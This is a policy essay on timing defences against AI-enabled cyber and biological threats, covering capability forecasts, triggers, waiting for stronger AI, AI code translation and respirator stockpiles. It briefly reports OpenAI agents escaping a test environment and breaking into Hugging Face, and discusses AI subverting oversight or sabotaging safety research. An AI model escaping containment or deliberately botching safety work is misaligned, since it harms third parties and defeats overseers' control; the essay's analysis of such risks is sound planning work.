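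Better methods can shorten the buffer by making a public model more dangerous after its release. For example, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of data. By Z.ai's figures, its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. GLM-5.2 was already public, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could have tried something similar. Few criminals could match Z.ai's resources, but a state might. Planners should therefore allow for what a public model could do after more training, as well as what it can do at release.

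### When there is no buffer

The buffer can disappear when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes during testing. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says the AI found previously unknown flaws on its own. Outside defenders had effectively no buffer because the capability was never confined to a safe place.

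The incident also reversed the advantage that Pilz and colleagues hoped defenders would have. Hugging Face could not get access to a sufficiently capable frontier model, so it defended itself with an open-weight one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* identifies that model as GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had judged it probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

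Open weights helped the defender in this case, but Hugging Face needed that help only because the test environment had failed. Outside companies don't know when a developer will first test a capable agent, so they have to rely on security measures already in place.

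## How can defences be scheduled when nobody knows the dates?

A planner who works back from a deadline needs a date, but forecasts of AI capabilities can shift by many months within a year. Several recent forecasts dated progress too late, and at least one famous forecast seems to have dated some of it too early. Planners can still choose when to start by comparing the consequences of starting too late with those of starting too early.

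### How far the dates have moved

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the best models' horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Going from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks would take about 21 months at the slowest rate and less than 10 months at the fastest.

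The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with METR's previous set of tasks and 131 days with the new one. Switching to the new set raised the estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent.

Britain's AISI uses a similar method for cyber attacks, but requires 80 per cent success. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, a figure repeated in the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat both trends, but leaves open whether they mark a faster trend or a single jump. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are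 doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

These revisions can shift a deadline by more than a year. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes almost five doublings, or about 39 months at the November rate and 23 at the February rate. But within a year of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six tasks longer than eight hours. Six tasks are a small sample, but a planner who had relied on either rate would probably have started too late.

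Professional forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' predictions of the longest time horizon, at 80 per cent success, that any model would reach on METR's tasks by the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 3 for the public. While the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's median and came within half an hour of the other two with more than seven months of the year left. The writer Ramez Naam later read METR's chart as putting the same model at 4 hours, above all three medians.

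Naam's main point, however, is about forecasts that overestimate progress. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which models would by now complete software tasks that take people months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares this with records of real work inside AI companies. The models achieved 80 per cent success on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of tasks models could complete by a factor of more than 100. Part of the gap may arise because specialists can work up to ten times as fast as the general programmers METR uses to measure task length.

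The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), thinks events are several months ahead of the same scenario, based on METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Events can be ahead of a forecast on one measure and behind it on another. The scenario's own forecasters have also changed direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that in 2025 they moved their dates for human-level AI later, and in 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier again. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* made the dates slightly earlier still.

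The benchmark errors should probably worry defenders more than Naam's figures reassure them. A criminal can try the same attack on many hospitals and needs only some of the attempts to succeed, so 80 per cent success on messy office work may be too strict a test. Naam's evidence matters more for attacks that need long, careful work inside a well-defended network.

### Why the early date matters most

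Suppose forecasters think criminals will get a dangerous capability in month 12 (25 per cent), month 24 (50 per cent) or month 48 (25 per cent). Hospitals need 18 months to put the matching defence in place. The table shows how many months hospitals would be unprotected in each case, and the probability-weighted average.

| Start | Finish | If month 12 | If month 24 | If month 48 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
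| Now | Month 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Month 6 | Month 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 | 6 | 0 | 7.5 |

Starting in month 6 instead of now doubles the expected time without protection, because the hospitals are twice as late if the threat comes early. Waiting a year makes it five times as long. Starting in month 6 looks sensible because the work finishes exactly on the median date and has the same 75 per cent chance of being on time as starting now.

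The early date matters even more if harm grows faster than the length of the gap, perhaps because criminals use the money from their first attacks to pay for more. If harm rises with the square of the gap, for example, the three plans score 9, 36 and 99, and waiting a year is eleven times as bad as starting now. In that case the hospitals should start immediately, even though there is a 75% chance that the threat is at least two years away.

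Even if they start now, they will be exposed for six months in the worst case. To close that gap, they would need a faster installation or a temporary measure.

The answer can change if early work is expensive. Each month of delay before month 6 adds a quarter of a month to the expected gap, because it matters only if the threat arrives in month 12. If an unprotected month costs £10 million, a month's delay costs £2.5 million on average, so hospitals that save £4 million for every month they wait should hold off until month 6. After that, further delay would also make them late if the threat arrives in month 24. The average cost of a month's delay then rises to £7.5 million, which is more than they save by waiting, so they should start. If an unprotected month costs £100 million instead, even the first month's delay costs £25 million on average, far more than the £4 million saved, and hospitals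 should start immediately.

Early work can also go out of date. If attackers change their methods so quickly that a defence lasts only 18 months, a defence the hospitals finish in month 18 expires in month 36. There is a 25 per cent chance that the threat appears after that, in which case the hospitals have to pay again.

### Triggers and how much time they leave

Hospitals can avoid some of this waste by agreeing on a trigger, which is an observation, such as a test result, that starts a prepared action. For example, IFP suggests that evidence that early versions of a model have new bio-offensive capabilities could start a build-up of protective equipment and wastewater testing. Anthropic has set a trigger for its own research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring its own AI development,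 by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one.

A trigger's notice has to be at least as long as the defence's lead time. Suppose a test reliably showed when the threat was 18 months away. The hospitals would start now if the threat was due in month 12, in month 6 if it was due in month 24, and in month 30 if it was due in month 48. Their expected gap would be 1.5 months, the same as if they started now in every case, but they wouldn't spend money years too soon. If the test gave only nine months' notice, they would be nine months late every time, which is worse on average than ignoring the test and starting in a year.

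The faster AI progresses, the less notice a test gives. The table shows how many months would pass between a trigger and the point when models can reliably complete eight-hour cyber tasks, which is the assumed deadline for the defence.

| Trigger: models complete tasks of | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 4.7 | 3 |
| 2 hours | 16 | 9.4 | 6 |
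| 1 hour | 24 | 14.1 | 9 |
| 30 minutes | 32 | 18.8 | 12 |

At AISI's November rate, a one-hour trigger leaves plenty of time for an 18-month defence. At the February rate it leaves too little, and the hospitals would need the 30-minute trigger. If the horizon doubles every three months, none of the four triggers is early enough. If the attackers are criminals who rely on open-weight models, planners also have the months those models take to catch up. An early trigger is more likely to be a false alarm, so it makes sense to start with cheap actions, such as listing vulnerable machines, and save the expensive ones for later triggers.

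The table assumes that every doubling takes the same time, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A planner who measured the pace on short tasks could therefore expect AI to handle long tasks earlier than it will.

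The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, changed several assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. Each change moved the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is 4.2 months, as AISI estimates for METR's software tasks, an error that large would make a trigger about five months early or late.

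### How triggers can fail

The people responsible for acting on a trigger may not agree that it has fired. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report had a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

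Almost four months had passed by then. If the hospitals' 18-month trigger fired four months late, their expected gap would rise from 1.5 months to 4.5. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions about the speed-up and promised to explain where the company stood in relation to its own policy. An organisation could reduce such delays by naming an outside judge in advance and acting once it is plausible that a threshold has been crossed, without waiting for proof.

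Tests can also become too easy to show further progress. The longest task in AISI's cyber set takes an expert 12 hours, so a trigger set at 16 hours could never fire reliably, however good the models became. AISI already limits how much text a model can process per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. METR's January set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

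METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. For instance, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such tasks are harder to saturate, meaning that models are less likely to pass nearly all of them, but they depend on human judges, so results may take longer and people may dispute them. A simpler precaution is for defenders to act once a model saturates a test, without waiting for a harder one.

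A prompt warning is of little use to an institution that can't act on it in time. IFP gives the example of formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets its specification. Verifying all the software in critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive today, but better AI could suddenly make it affordable. Governments would still have to buy the new software through their usual slow procedures. If a trigger gives nine months' notice, governments need to settle the budget, contracts and authority to act before it fires.

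### Spreading work across early and late dates

A funder can also pay for several projects that suit different dates. In the hospital example, one project might disconnect the most critical machines from the internet. This might take six months and halve the harm of each unprotected month. Doing it while building the main defence would cut the hospitals' expected harm from 1.5 unprotected months to the equivalent of 0.75. Another project might rewrite the hospitals' software to remove whole classes of flaws. If that takes 42 months, it would be too late for a threat that arrives in month 12 but ready for one that arrives in month 48.

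Each project needs enough money to be useful, because a half-built defence may protect nobody. Dividing the money 25–50–25 to match the forecast would therefore be a mistake. Cotton-Barratt's case for extra effort on early dates is another reason not to use that split.

The funder can pay for the first year of the rewrite and then decide whether to continue. If the threat hasn't arrived in month 12, the chance of month 24 rises from a half to two thirds, and the chance of month 48 from a quarter to one third. This makes the main defence more urgent, but it also strengthens the case for continuing the rewrite.

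### Preparations that help on any date

Some preparations are useful whichever forecast is right, because they shorten the lead time. If hospitals agree contracts and maintenance schedules in advance, they might cut it from 18 months to 12. Starting now would then leave no gap, and waiting a year would leave an expected gap of 3 months instead of 7.5. A trigger that gives 12 months' notice would also be early enough.

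To find out which preparations a country is missing, *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring its vulnerability, its ability to cope with a shock, and its longer-term efforts to adapt. For cyber attacks, the indicators could include how many organisations install patches and how many security professionals are available. For chemical and biological attacks, they could include stockpiles of medical supplies and training for emergency workers.

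Gandhi and colleagues tried this on Australia using public data, and found that the country might benefit from better stockpiling and from screening purchases of materials for chemical and biological weapons. They couldn't say whether Australia was ready enough, because they had no agreed standard for readiness. Up-to-date information was often hard to find, especially for cyber security. A government can still use the exercise to find where its lead times are likely to be long, without forecasting when a particular capability will arrive.

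### When several deadlines move together

If AI speeds up AI research, it would bring many dangerous capabilities forward, making it less likely that when one threat comes early, another will come late and free up staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that this could hasten several destructive capabilities without speeding up the human and institutional responses to them. Understanding a new technology and working out a response already takes years.

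Suppose three threats are expected in months 12, 24 and 36. One team needs nine months to build and install each defence, so it finishes in months 9, 18 and 27, before each threat arrives. If AI progress doubles in speed, the threats arrive in months 6, 12 and 18, and the team is late for all three. AI may also speed up the team's programming. If programming takes three of the nine months and AI halves that time, each defence takes seven and a half months, but the team is still late for all three threats because installation takes as long as before.

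A shared cause also makes it more likely that all the threats arrive early. If three threats each have a 25 per cent chance of coming early and their dates are independent, the chance that all three do is about 1.6 per cent. If their dates move together completely, it is 25 per cent. An emergency team large enough for one crisis at a time might be adequate if the dates are independent but badly overstretched if they move together.

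Some evidence suggests that the speed-up has begun. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though Rodriguez reports a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited by Naam, think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily settle the question. The estimate also covers only one company, and only tasks with clear measures of success.

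Chan and colleagues point out that faster research could speed up work on defensive tools as well as attacks, and that rapid progress might push governments into reforms. But they worry that safety is harder to measure than capability, which may make safety research harder to automate. They recommend that companies track safety and capability separately, along with how researchers spend their time, how much computing power goes to each activity, and how often AI systems try to subvert oversight.

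Planners could use such figures as a shared trigger. If AI research speeds up sharply, they should bring forward the dates for every defence, without waiting for a separate warning about each threat. They would need several measures, because some are unreliable alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would without AI, while METR estimated that the company's actual progress had sped up about twofold.

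## Should defences be built now with weaker AI, or later with stronger AI?

Faster AI progress makes threats arrive sooner, but it also gives defenders better tools. If next year's AI can do in six months what would take today's AI two years, a team that waits could finish before a team that starts now. Whether waiting helps depends mostly on how much of the work AI can do and whether a team that starts now can switch to better models partway through.

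### The wait calculation

In a half-joking 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, University of Arizona astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out the case for waiting. They imagined a group with a fixed budget and a very long calculation to run. Under Moore's law, the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, so the group can either buy a computer today or wait and buy a faster one.

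Suppose the calculation would take *N* months on today's computer, the group waits *s* months, and speed doubles every *D* months. The group then finishes after

*s* + *N* × 2^(−*s*/*D*) months.

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but also shortens the calculation. Waiting is worthwhile while each month shortens the calculation by more than a month, which is true until the calculation would take about 1.44 times the doubling time. With an 18-month doubling time, that is 26 months. The group should therefore start any shorter calculation immediately and put off a longer one until a new computer could do it in 26 months. For a 41-month calculation, this means waiting a year and finishing about three months sooner.

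The same formula works for AI labour if a job's speed is fixed when it starts. The table shows the results for a job that would take today's AI 24 months.

| AI speed doubles every | Best start | Job then takes | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | now | 24 months | month 24 |
| 12 months | month 5.7 | 17.3 months | month 23 |
| 8 months | month 8.4 | 11.5 months | month 20 |
| 4 months | month 8.2 | 5.8 months | month 14 |

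If speed doubles every year, the team should wait about six months, but this saves only one month overall. If speed doubles every four months, the team should wait about eight months and will finish ten months sooner than if it had started immediately. Planners can't use METR's or AISI's doubling times directly in this formula, because those measure the length of tasks that models can complete, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily work twice as fast.

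Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied similar reasoning to a voyage to Barnard's Star. Travellers who leave too early risk finding that people in a faster ship have already settled there. But a civilisation that always expects faster ships might never leave, a problem Kennedy called an incentive trap. He showed that, at a given rate of growth, there is a best departure date, so travellers have no reason to wait beyond it.

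Unlike a crew in deep space, which can't change its engine, a team that rents AI over the internet can usually switch to a newer model, and this removes much of the case for waiting. If the team starts now and always uses the latest AI, the 24-month job ends around month 15 when AI speed doubles every year, and around month 9.5 when it doubles every four months. Each is earlier than the corresponding best date in the table.

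Waiting can still save money. With a four-month doubling time, a team that waits until month 8.2 and then keeps upgrading finishes in about month 12. This is almost three months later than if it had started immediately, but the team pays for only four months of work instead of nine and a half. The original formula is still a good guide when a team can't upgrade, for example because its contract names one approved model, or when a better model would have to redo the earlier work.

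### Deadlines, installation and wrong forecasts

The formula gives the earliest finish, but a defence also has a deadline. Suppose AI's working speed doubles every four months, the team can't switch to newer AI partway through, and the defence is due in month 18. If the job would take 24 months with today's AI, starting now would miss the deadline by six months, while starting any time between month 3 and month 16 would meet it. Waiting until month 16 is risky, though, because AI might stop improving. If it stopped in month 8, a job begun that month would still end in month 14, but one begun in month 16 would end in month 22.

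If the deadline is month 12, the team can't finish the whole job in time, whenever it starts. It could instead protect only the most important half of the systems. It would finish that half in month 12 if it started today, or in month 10 if it started in month 4 and AI improved as expected.

Slow adoption makes waiting less useful. Suppose 12 of the 24 months are programming and the other 12 are installation, which takes just as long with better AI. With a four-month doubling time, the team should wait four months, and it finishes in month 22 instead of month 24. The benefit of waiting falls from ten months to two. If programming speed doubles only once a year, any wait delays the defence. Many defences have physical steps that better AI doesn't speed up.

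Forecasts of AI progress may also be wrong. *Simulations* (2012), a physics paper that makes the same argument for waiting, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail. Suppose a team waits eight months because it expects AI speed to double every four months. If speed doubles every twelve months instead, the team finishes in month 23, about when it would have finished without waiting. If AI doesn't improve at all, it finishes in month 32. Kennedy similarly found that leaving earlier may be better if growth rates change.

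Using AI tools now also teaches people how to automate their work, which is why Forethought recommends using them somewhat before they seem worthwhile. And defenders may not have access to a stronger model even when one exists. Hugging Face, for example, had to defend itself with an open-weight model.

### Two defences that might soon become cheap

Formal verification is a good candidate for waiting because it needs a lot of skilled labour today and better AI could soon do much of that work. IFP recommends building the measurements that would show when to act, and the policies and relationships needed to act quickly, instead of trying to verify all critical infrastructure early.

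A second proposal, Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry's *The Great Refactor* (IFP, 2025), would start sooner. It calls for a non-profit that would use AI to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. Much of the world's important software is written in C and C++, older languages that let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. Such errors account for around 70 per cent of the security flaws in these programs. Rust prevents most of them because its compiler (the tool that turns code into a working program) rejects code that might misuse memory.

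That is about a dollar a line. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Wallach runs TRACTOR, a programme at the American defence research agency DARPA that funds ways to translate C into Rust automatically.

Bradley and Sastry estimate that their project would save about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit one flaw in 200, at a cost of $4.8 million each, so the expected loss per flaw is $24,000. If AI helped attackers exploit one in 100 instead, the expected loss would double. Waiting for stronger AI can therefore make rewriting code cheaper but increase the losses from attacks in the meantime.

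The proposal has limits. Attackers would turn to other methods, such as deceiving staff, and many organisations would be slow to install the new code. Bradley and Sastry also expected the main constraint to become the time people have to review translations.

### What AI translation has achieved since

Progress since then has been fast. By February 2026, AI tools could reliably translate programs of up to 5,000 lines with oversight, according to daily.dev's summary of an article in *IEEE Spectrum*. In May, Jarred Sumner used AI to translate a program more than a hundred times that size.

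*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude converted Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner had originally written Bun in Zig, which, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. The Zig code ran to 535,496 lines, and he thought a small team of engineers would have needed a year to convert it. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had a commercial interest in the result. He also had access to an unreleased model, which volunteers maintaining an ordinary open-source library could not have used.

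He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to converting Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. When he started the full run, the AI agents began interfering with one another's files within about two minutes, so he banned the commands responsible. One agent translated each file and two others reviewed it for errors. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught code that would have freed the same memory twice.

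The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days. None of the code worked at that point, and Claude spent another 12 hours fixing around 1,600 compiler errors. The agents then worked on the new version until it passed Bun's existing tests. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and corrected their instructions when he saw problems.

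The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. At that rate, 100 million lines would cost about $31 million, within the budget for The Great Refactor. But Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, notes that the figure doesn't seem to include the cost of the computers that had been running tests almost constantly since then. The figure also leaves out staff time.

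Bun's developers merged the new code into the main version of the program on 14 May. Willison (2026) found signs that his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was already running the unreleased version, as Sumner had claimed. The stable public release came 14 weeks after the merge, on 20 August (Bun, 2026). It also included many new features, so the developers didn't spend all of that time checking the translation.

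Much still needed checking. *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions 11 rounds of security review and 19 known cases where something that used to work had broken, all of which the developers said they had fixed. About 4 per cent of the code was in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its memory checks. By Lockwood's count, open proposals for code changes from Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475 on 27 July. An open proposal isn't necessarily a fault, but a person or a program has to decide what to do with it.

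Techzine's Dutch report *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* describes critics who said the developers had changed some tests so that the Rust version would pass. The Russian report says the developers didn't delete or skip any tests. Both accounts could be true, since developers can change a test without deleting or skipping it.

Bun was probably an easier case than many of the libraries Bradley and Sastry have in mind. Its tests contain about a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. Wallach says that old programs often lack good tests, and that showing a translation is equivalent to the original is harder than producing it. One of his examples is a short C program that greets whoever the user names, and can crash if the user gives no name. A translator could preserve the crash or print a greeting without a name. If nobody wrote down what the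 program should do, it is unclear which translation is right.

For a program like Bun, waiting for faster AI would now save little time. If a future model halved the 11-day translation, the stable release would come less than a week sooner. Better models could still help by checking code more reliably, particularly where existing tests are poor.

### Work that keeps its value

Forethought says some current work will soon be obsolete, and that people can leave a task for later if AI will soon do it cheaply. Tests are one preparation that can last. Bun's developers wrote theirs to find faults in the Zig version, and the same tests later made the AI translation possible. Someone who wants to protect an important C library could write good tests for it now and translate it later. The tests would be useful even if the library were never translated.

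Graded tests can also make AI better at a task, because a developer who can score answers automatically can train a model on a very large number of attempts. Google DeepMind did this when its Go program AlphaGo played against itself. Forethought suggests that a prize for better tests might sometimes achieve more than collecting training data directly.

Data collected now keeps its value if the next model can also learn from it. Forethought suggests collecting examples of decision-makers' past mistakes, or the working notes that researchers usually throw away. For cyber defence, this could mean records of old flaws and how people fixed them. Some of this effort may still be wasted, because a stronger model might need fewer examples.

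*Scaffolding*, the software around a model that gives it tools and divides a task into steps, is more likely to go out of date. IFP sees little point in spending heavily on complex scaffolding for translation, because general models will probably improve enough to do without it. Forethought thinks scaffolding can be worth building even if the next generation of models makes it obsolete, provided it helps during a critical period or produces useful data. These positions are compatible because the choice depends on how soon the defence is needed. A project that runs until 2030 can wait for better models, but hospitals facing a threat in six months may need scaffolding to make today's models work.

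User trust and procurement rules can outlast several generations of models. Bradley and Sastry want the organisation to work closely with the maintainers of existing libraries, who may not know Rust but will have to look after the new code. They also want the US government to favour memory-safe software in its purchasing guidelines. This preparation can take longer than the best wait in any row of the table above. Wallach dates his idea for replacing C to December 2022, but TRACTOR's research teams didn't start until June 2025. A funder who plans to wait eight months for better AI should probably start preparing now.

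Defenders may also need guaranteed access to computing power, which Forethought expects to have a greater effect on each project's speed as AI does more of the research. A firm agreement with the company leaders and officials who allocate computing power would be safer than relying on goodwill, because defenders are likely to need it when everyone else wants it too.

### When stronger AI is itself the danger

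Waiting for a stronger model makes sense only if people can safely use it. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), an essay on using AI labour to reduce the risks from AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help greatly with safety but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. In the wait calculation, starting later always means working with faster AI, but Carlsmith's argument adds a point after which the AI may be too dangerous to use.

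How long this period lasts depends partly on what people do during it. Carlsmith wants AI labour to help make systems safer, measure how dangerous they are, and hold back development when the risk is too high. Holding back would give people more time with models that are useful but still controllable. Better security and monitoring could also extend the period by making it safe to use more capable models. This is a reason to do that work first, even though a later model could do it faster.

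The period might be short, or might not exist at all if AI becomes dangerous before it becomes good at safety research. People might also fail to notice if a model did the research badly, whether by mistake or on purpose. With Bun, a million checks could reveal many of Claude's mistakes, but nobody has a comparable set of checks for an argument that a new AI system is safe. People may therefore get more reliable help from a weaker model whose reasoning they can follow than from a stronger one they have to trust.

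## Which defences can AI labour not speed up much?

More thinking, even by a trustworthy AI system, does little to shorten *physical bottlenecks*, such as waiting for a volunteer's immune system to respond to a vaccine or for a factory machine to arrive. These bottlenecks take up most of the lead time for respirators, cleaner indoor air, vaccines and new control equipment in power stations. Outbreak detection and changes to AI chips also have physical steps.

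### The limit on speeding up part of a job

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the general problem in 1967, when engineers hoped to speed up programs by running them on many processors. Some parts of a program can't be divided among processors. As the rest gets faster, those parts take up nearly all of the running time.

Suppose a defence needs 12 months of thinking, such as design, programming and paperwork, and 12 months of physical work. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the total falls from 24 months to 13.2. Making it a hundred times faster brings the total to about 12.1 months, and no speed-up brings it below 12. In general, a project with *T* months of thinking and *P* months of physical work takes

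*P* + *T*/*k* months

when AI makes the thinking *k* times faster. After the first tenfold gain, only 1.2 months of thinking are left, so cutting two months from the physical work would help more than any further improvement in AI.

### Why the physical work should usually go first

The order of the two parts also matters. Suppose one team has to do both, AI speed doubles every four months, and the team can't change models partway through a job. If the parts are independent, the team can start with the physical work and finish it in month 12. By then AI is eight times as fast as today, so the thinking takes 1.5 months and the project ends in month 13.5.

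If the team does the thinking first, it finishes around month 22, even if it waits the best length of time before starting. Doing the physical work while AI improves saves far more time than waiting. The gap narrows if the team can switch to newer models as it works, but building first still finishes in month 13.3, compared with month 18.5 for thinking first. With a second team, both parts could be done at the same time and finished in month 12.

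Building first fails when the work depends on a finished design, since a factory can't make a controller that nobody has designed. But often only some of the thinking has to come first. If three of the 12 months of thinking are essential design work, the team can do those, build for a year, and then do the other nine months' worth in about three weeks, finishing before month 16.

Building early also risks building the wrong thing. If later thinking shows that the team must redo all the physical work, the project ends in month 25.5, later than if the team had thought first. Building first still finishes sooner on average unless the chance of having to start again is above about 70 per cent. A team that would have to pay for the building twice might accept only a much lower chance.

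### Masks and respirators

The research on respirators is mostly done. N95s are disposable masks that filter out at least 95 per cent of very small particles, and elastomeric respirators have a reusable rubber-like facepiece with replaceable filters. The delays come from approval, production and getting the equipment to workers.

American manufacturers need approval for their respirators from NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research. CDC's *Average Number of Days for New Approvals Granted by Schedule* gives an average of 95 days between 2012 and 2016 for the category that includes N95s. Gaulin's *NIOSH Updates Respirator Approval Program to Speed Certifications and Curb Counterfeits* reports that the average for all respirators fell from 100 days in 2024 to 65 after mid-May 2025. NIOSH credited simpler procedures, cross-trained staff and more help for applicants, none of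 which requires AI. Officials can go even faster in an emergency. During the COVID-19 pandemic, NIOSH expected to complete review and testing for new domestic manufacturers within 14 days without waiving any requirements, according to its notice *Contact NPPTL*.

Production takes longer. The filter in an N95 is made of meltblown fabric, a dense mesh of fine plastic fibres. Associated Press' *Scarcity Of Key Material Squeezes Medical Mask Manufacturing* reported in 2020 that a machine for making this fabric took a year to arrive. American factories produced about 42 million N95s a month before the pandemic, and an industry association projected 168 million a month by October 2020. Even that fourfold increase would provide only about three masks a month for each of the roughly 50 million essential workers in the United States.

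Companies that had bought machines in advance could respond sooner. Star Tribune's *3M's complicated road to enough N95 capacity took many hands* says that 3M bought extra equipment after the SARS and H1N1 influenza outbreaks. By May 2020, 3M had doubled its worldwide output since January, to 1.1 billion respirators a year (3M, 2020). It then needed new equipment to increase output further.

A stockpile avoids the wait for production. The American national stockpile held about 540 million N95s in 2022. At one mask a day, those would last essential workers barely 10 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. A reusable respirator costs $20 to $40 and can last a worker for a whole pandemic. In storage, the facepiece often keeps for ten years and the filters for five, and stockpiling them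 takes about 1.5 per cent of the warehouse space of an equivalent supply of N95s.

*The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection* (Walker, Straus and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 58 million reusable respirators would protect America's essential workers for 150 days. At $20 to $40 each, they would cost about $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion. The agency that runs the stockpile budgeted $1 billion for everything in it in the 2026 financial year (ASPR, 2026). Walker and colleagues suggest starting with 200,000 respirators, for about $10 million, to protect many of the hospital workers most at risk in the first months.

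Progress has been slow for reasons that AI doesn't affect. At the meeting Walker and colleagues describe, several participants complained that people had been discussing the need for more reusable respirators for over two decades. The national stockpile had no specific mandate to hold protective equipment, and the emergency money that once paid for it had run out. In March 2026, *Strategic National Stockpile Overview* (Christie, 2026) listed protective equipment only as a subject of continuing discussions between the White House and health officials.

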